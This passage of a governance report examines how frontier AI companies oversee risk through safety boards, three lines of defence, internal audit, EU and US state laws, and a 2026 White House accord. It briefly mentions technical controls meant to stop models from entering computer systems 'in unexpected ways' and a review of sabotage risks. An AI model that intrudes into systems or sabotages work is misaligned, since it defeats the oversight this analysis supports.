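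Voting rules can also weaken a board. If seven of ten members attend a meeting, a proposal needs four votes under a rule that requires a majority of those present, but six under a rule that requires a majority of all members. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high threshold can bias a board towards inaction. A divided safety board delays a release that needs its approval, but allows one that goes ahead unless the board votes to stop it. A company that wants a cautious board should therefore require approval for each release, and accept that absences will sometimes delay a harmless model.

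Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that most ethics boards support or duplicate work done elsewhere. They defend this as an extra layer of protection against severe risks, but warn that other teams may check less carefully if they rely on the board.

### Three lines of defence

The same worry applies to a popular scheme for dividing responsibility for risk, which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts to AI companies. The first line consists of the researchers and product teams, who manage the risks their work creates. The second line consists of specialists in risk, law and compliance, who help the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, a team independent of management that examines how well the other two are working and reports to the directors. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would fit best in the second line, and the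 directors on the Safety and Security Committee would receive the auditors' reports.

This division can reveal risks that nobody manages because each team thinks another is responsible. Other industries already use it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent said their organization did. However, Schuett found no high-quality studies showing that it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. For example, in a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. But passing an audit may make managers feel safer even if the risk has not declined.

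Critics argue that several lines of defence create a false sense of security, because each group assumes that another will catch its mistakes. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 10 percent of serious flaws. Two such reviewers working independently would both miss only 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). If each relaxes because of the other and misses 40 percent, both would miss 16 percent, which is more than one careful reviewer would miss alone. Giving the lines different tasks reduces this danger. For example, instead of repeating the evaluators' tests, auditors can check whether they were run on the right version of a model.

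Critics also object to the cost and bureaucracy, and point out that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. Schuett accepts these shortcomings but thinks a company can limit them through how it sets up the scheme.

### An auditor for the directors

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for the third line on the grounds that directors work part-time and learn about risk mainly from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. If a chief risk officer reports that a risk is low, the head of internal audit can tell the directors whether to believe it. Auditors could also check whether a company follows its safety framework, attend meetings where staff discuss test results, and receive complaints from employees who do not trust their managers.

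An auditor with access to the joint safety board's records could have corrected what Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors in 2022 about the enhancements to GPT-4. An auditor might also have helped before the Hugging Face incident. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that staff concerns about the models' cybersecurity went unheeded months before the attack. A separate route to the directors means that one manager's decision to ignore a concern is not final, though the directors may still not act.

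Internal audit can slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors could have found flaws that delayed the release by additional weeks or months. He argues that a delay can also benefit the company, citing Alphabet, which lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example shows that a rushed launch can be expensive, but not that an auditor would have caught the mistakes. Two other problems are harder to solve. Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent, and few people understand both auditing and advanced AI.

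*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out practical options for auditing a model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and protection of the weights), and governance, including who can override a safety decision. A governance audit is the cheapest and stays accurate the longest, but it can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but had not patched known vulnerabilities, so an audit of its governance documents alone might have been reassuring.

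To deal with the shortage of expertise, Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. The company can keep its most sensitive information with its own auditors, while the outsiders add technical skill and some independence. But the outsiders may have to rely on what the company tells them. For example, METR based its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks mainly on the company's answers about detailed assumptions, without directly inspecting the most sensitive evidence.

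Audits are also difficult to time. Annual audits are normal in other industries, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. A company at that pace would release about three models between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance, more frequent ones for the riskiest areas, and a rapid review of six to eight weeks after any unexpected event. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying the model might be Critical, so even a rapid review begun that day would have ended after the release.

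Audits therefore cannot replace a decision on each release. Williams and Freund suggested, for example, that directors approve releases of Anthropic's most capable models. Directors with that power would still need auditors, or someone equally independent, to tell them whether the evidence was sound.

### Duties under European and state law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes close to requiring three lines of defence. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 8 requires signatories to define who is responsible for their models' systemic risks, meaning the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. It divides these responsibilities into "oversight", "ownership", "support and monitoring" and "assurance". The last three correspond closely to the first, second and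 third lines.

As Gomez and colleagues explain, a signatory must report the results of its assurance work to its management body or an equivalent, such as the board. It can choose who does the work. A company could therefore assign assurance to an independent audit team or to a few employees with other duties, though the audit team would be much more useful to the directors.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, the company's "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The law does not require a safety board or specify who must approve a release, so a company with weak governance can comply by describing it accurately. A company can also reduce its legal risk by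 promising less, as critics say OpenAI did in its Frontier Governance Framework.

SB 53 has stricter rules on complaints. Large developers must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations of the law. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. It must leave out any officer or director whom the employee accuses. Anthropic's policy already promised its directors quarterly updates on suspected violations. The California law also forbids retaliation against these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to certain managers and colleagues or to state and federal authorities. That protection does not cover conversations with outside evaluators, which Tomek Korbak says OpenAI gave as its reason for dismissing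 him.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a business news site, it also covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. The shorter deadline gives companies good reason to get warnings from on-call staff to senior people quickly. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the threshold and a far smaller share for the largest companies.

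Illinois went further on outside checks with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so companies have more than a year to decide which employees will prepare the evidence and follow up on the findings. Without internal auditors, that work may fall to the managers whose decisions the outside auditors are examining.

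### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, SpaceX's AI business, signed a four-point accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to give their oversight staff enough power, and to accept independent assessments. A committee of each company's board would review internal progress reports on the controls.

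The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that followed:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
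| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls on its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They could address the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face incident. The promises about oversight are looser. A company must hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The companies will only "aim" to hold the committee meeting, and its stated purpose is to review compliance with the accord, which is narrower than deciding whether a model is safe to release. If the committee sees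 only management's progress reports, it will also depend on management for its information, which is the problem internal audit is meant to solve.

Journalists and legislators can still use the dates to check in January whether each company has named an auditor. The government has also warned AI companies that it will not tolerate late notification of incidents or inadequate corrective action. However, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties for a company that breaks it.
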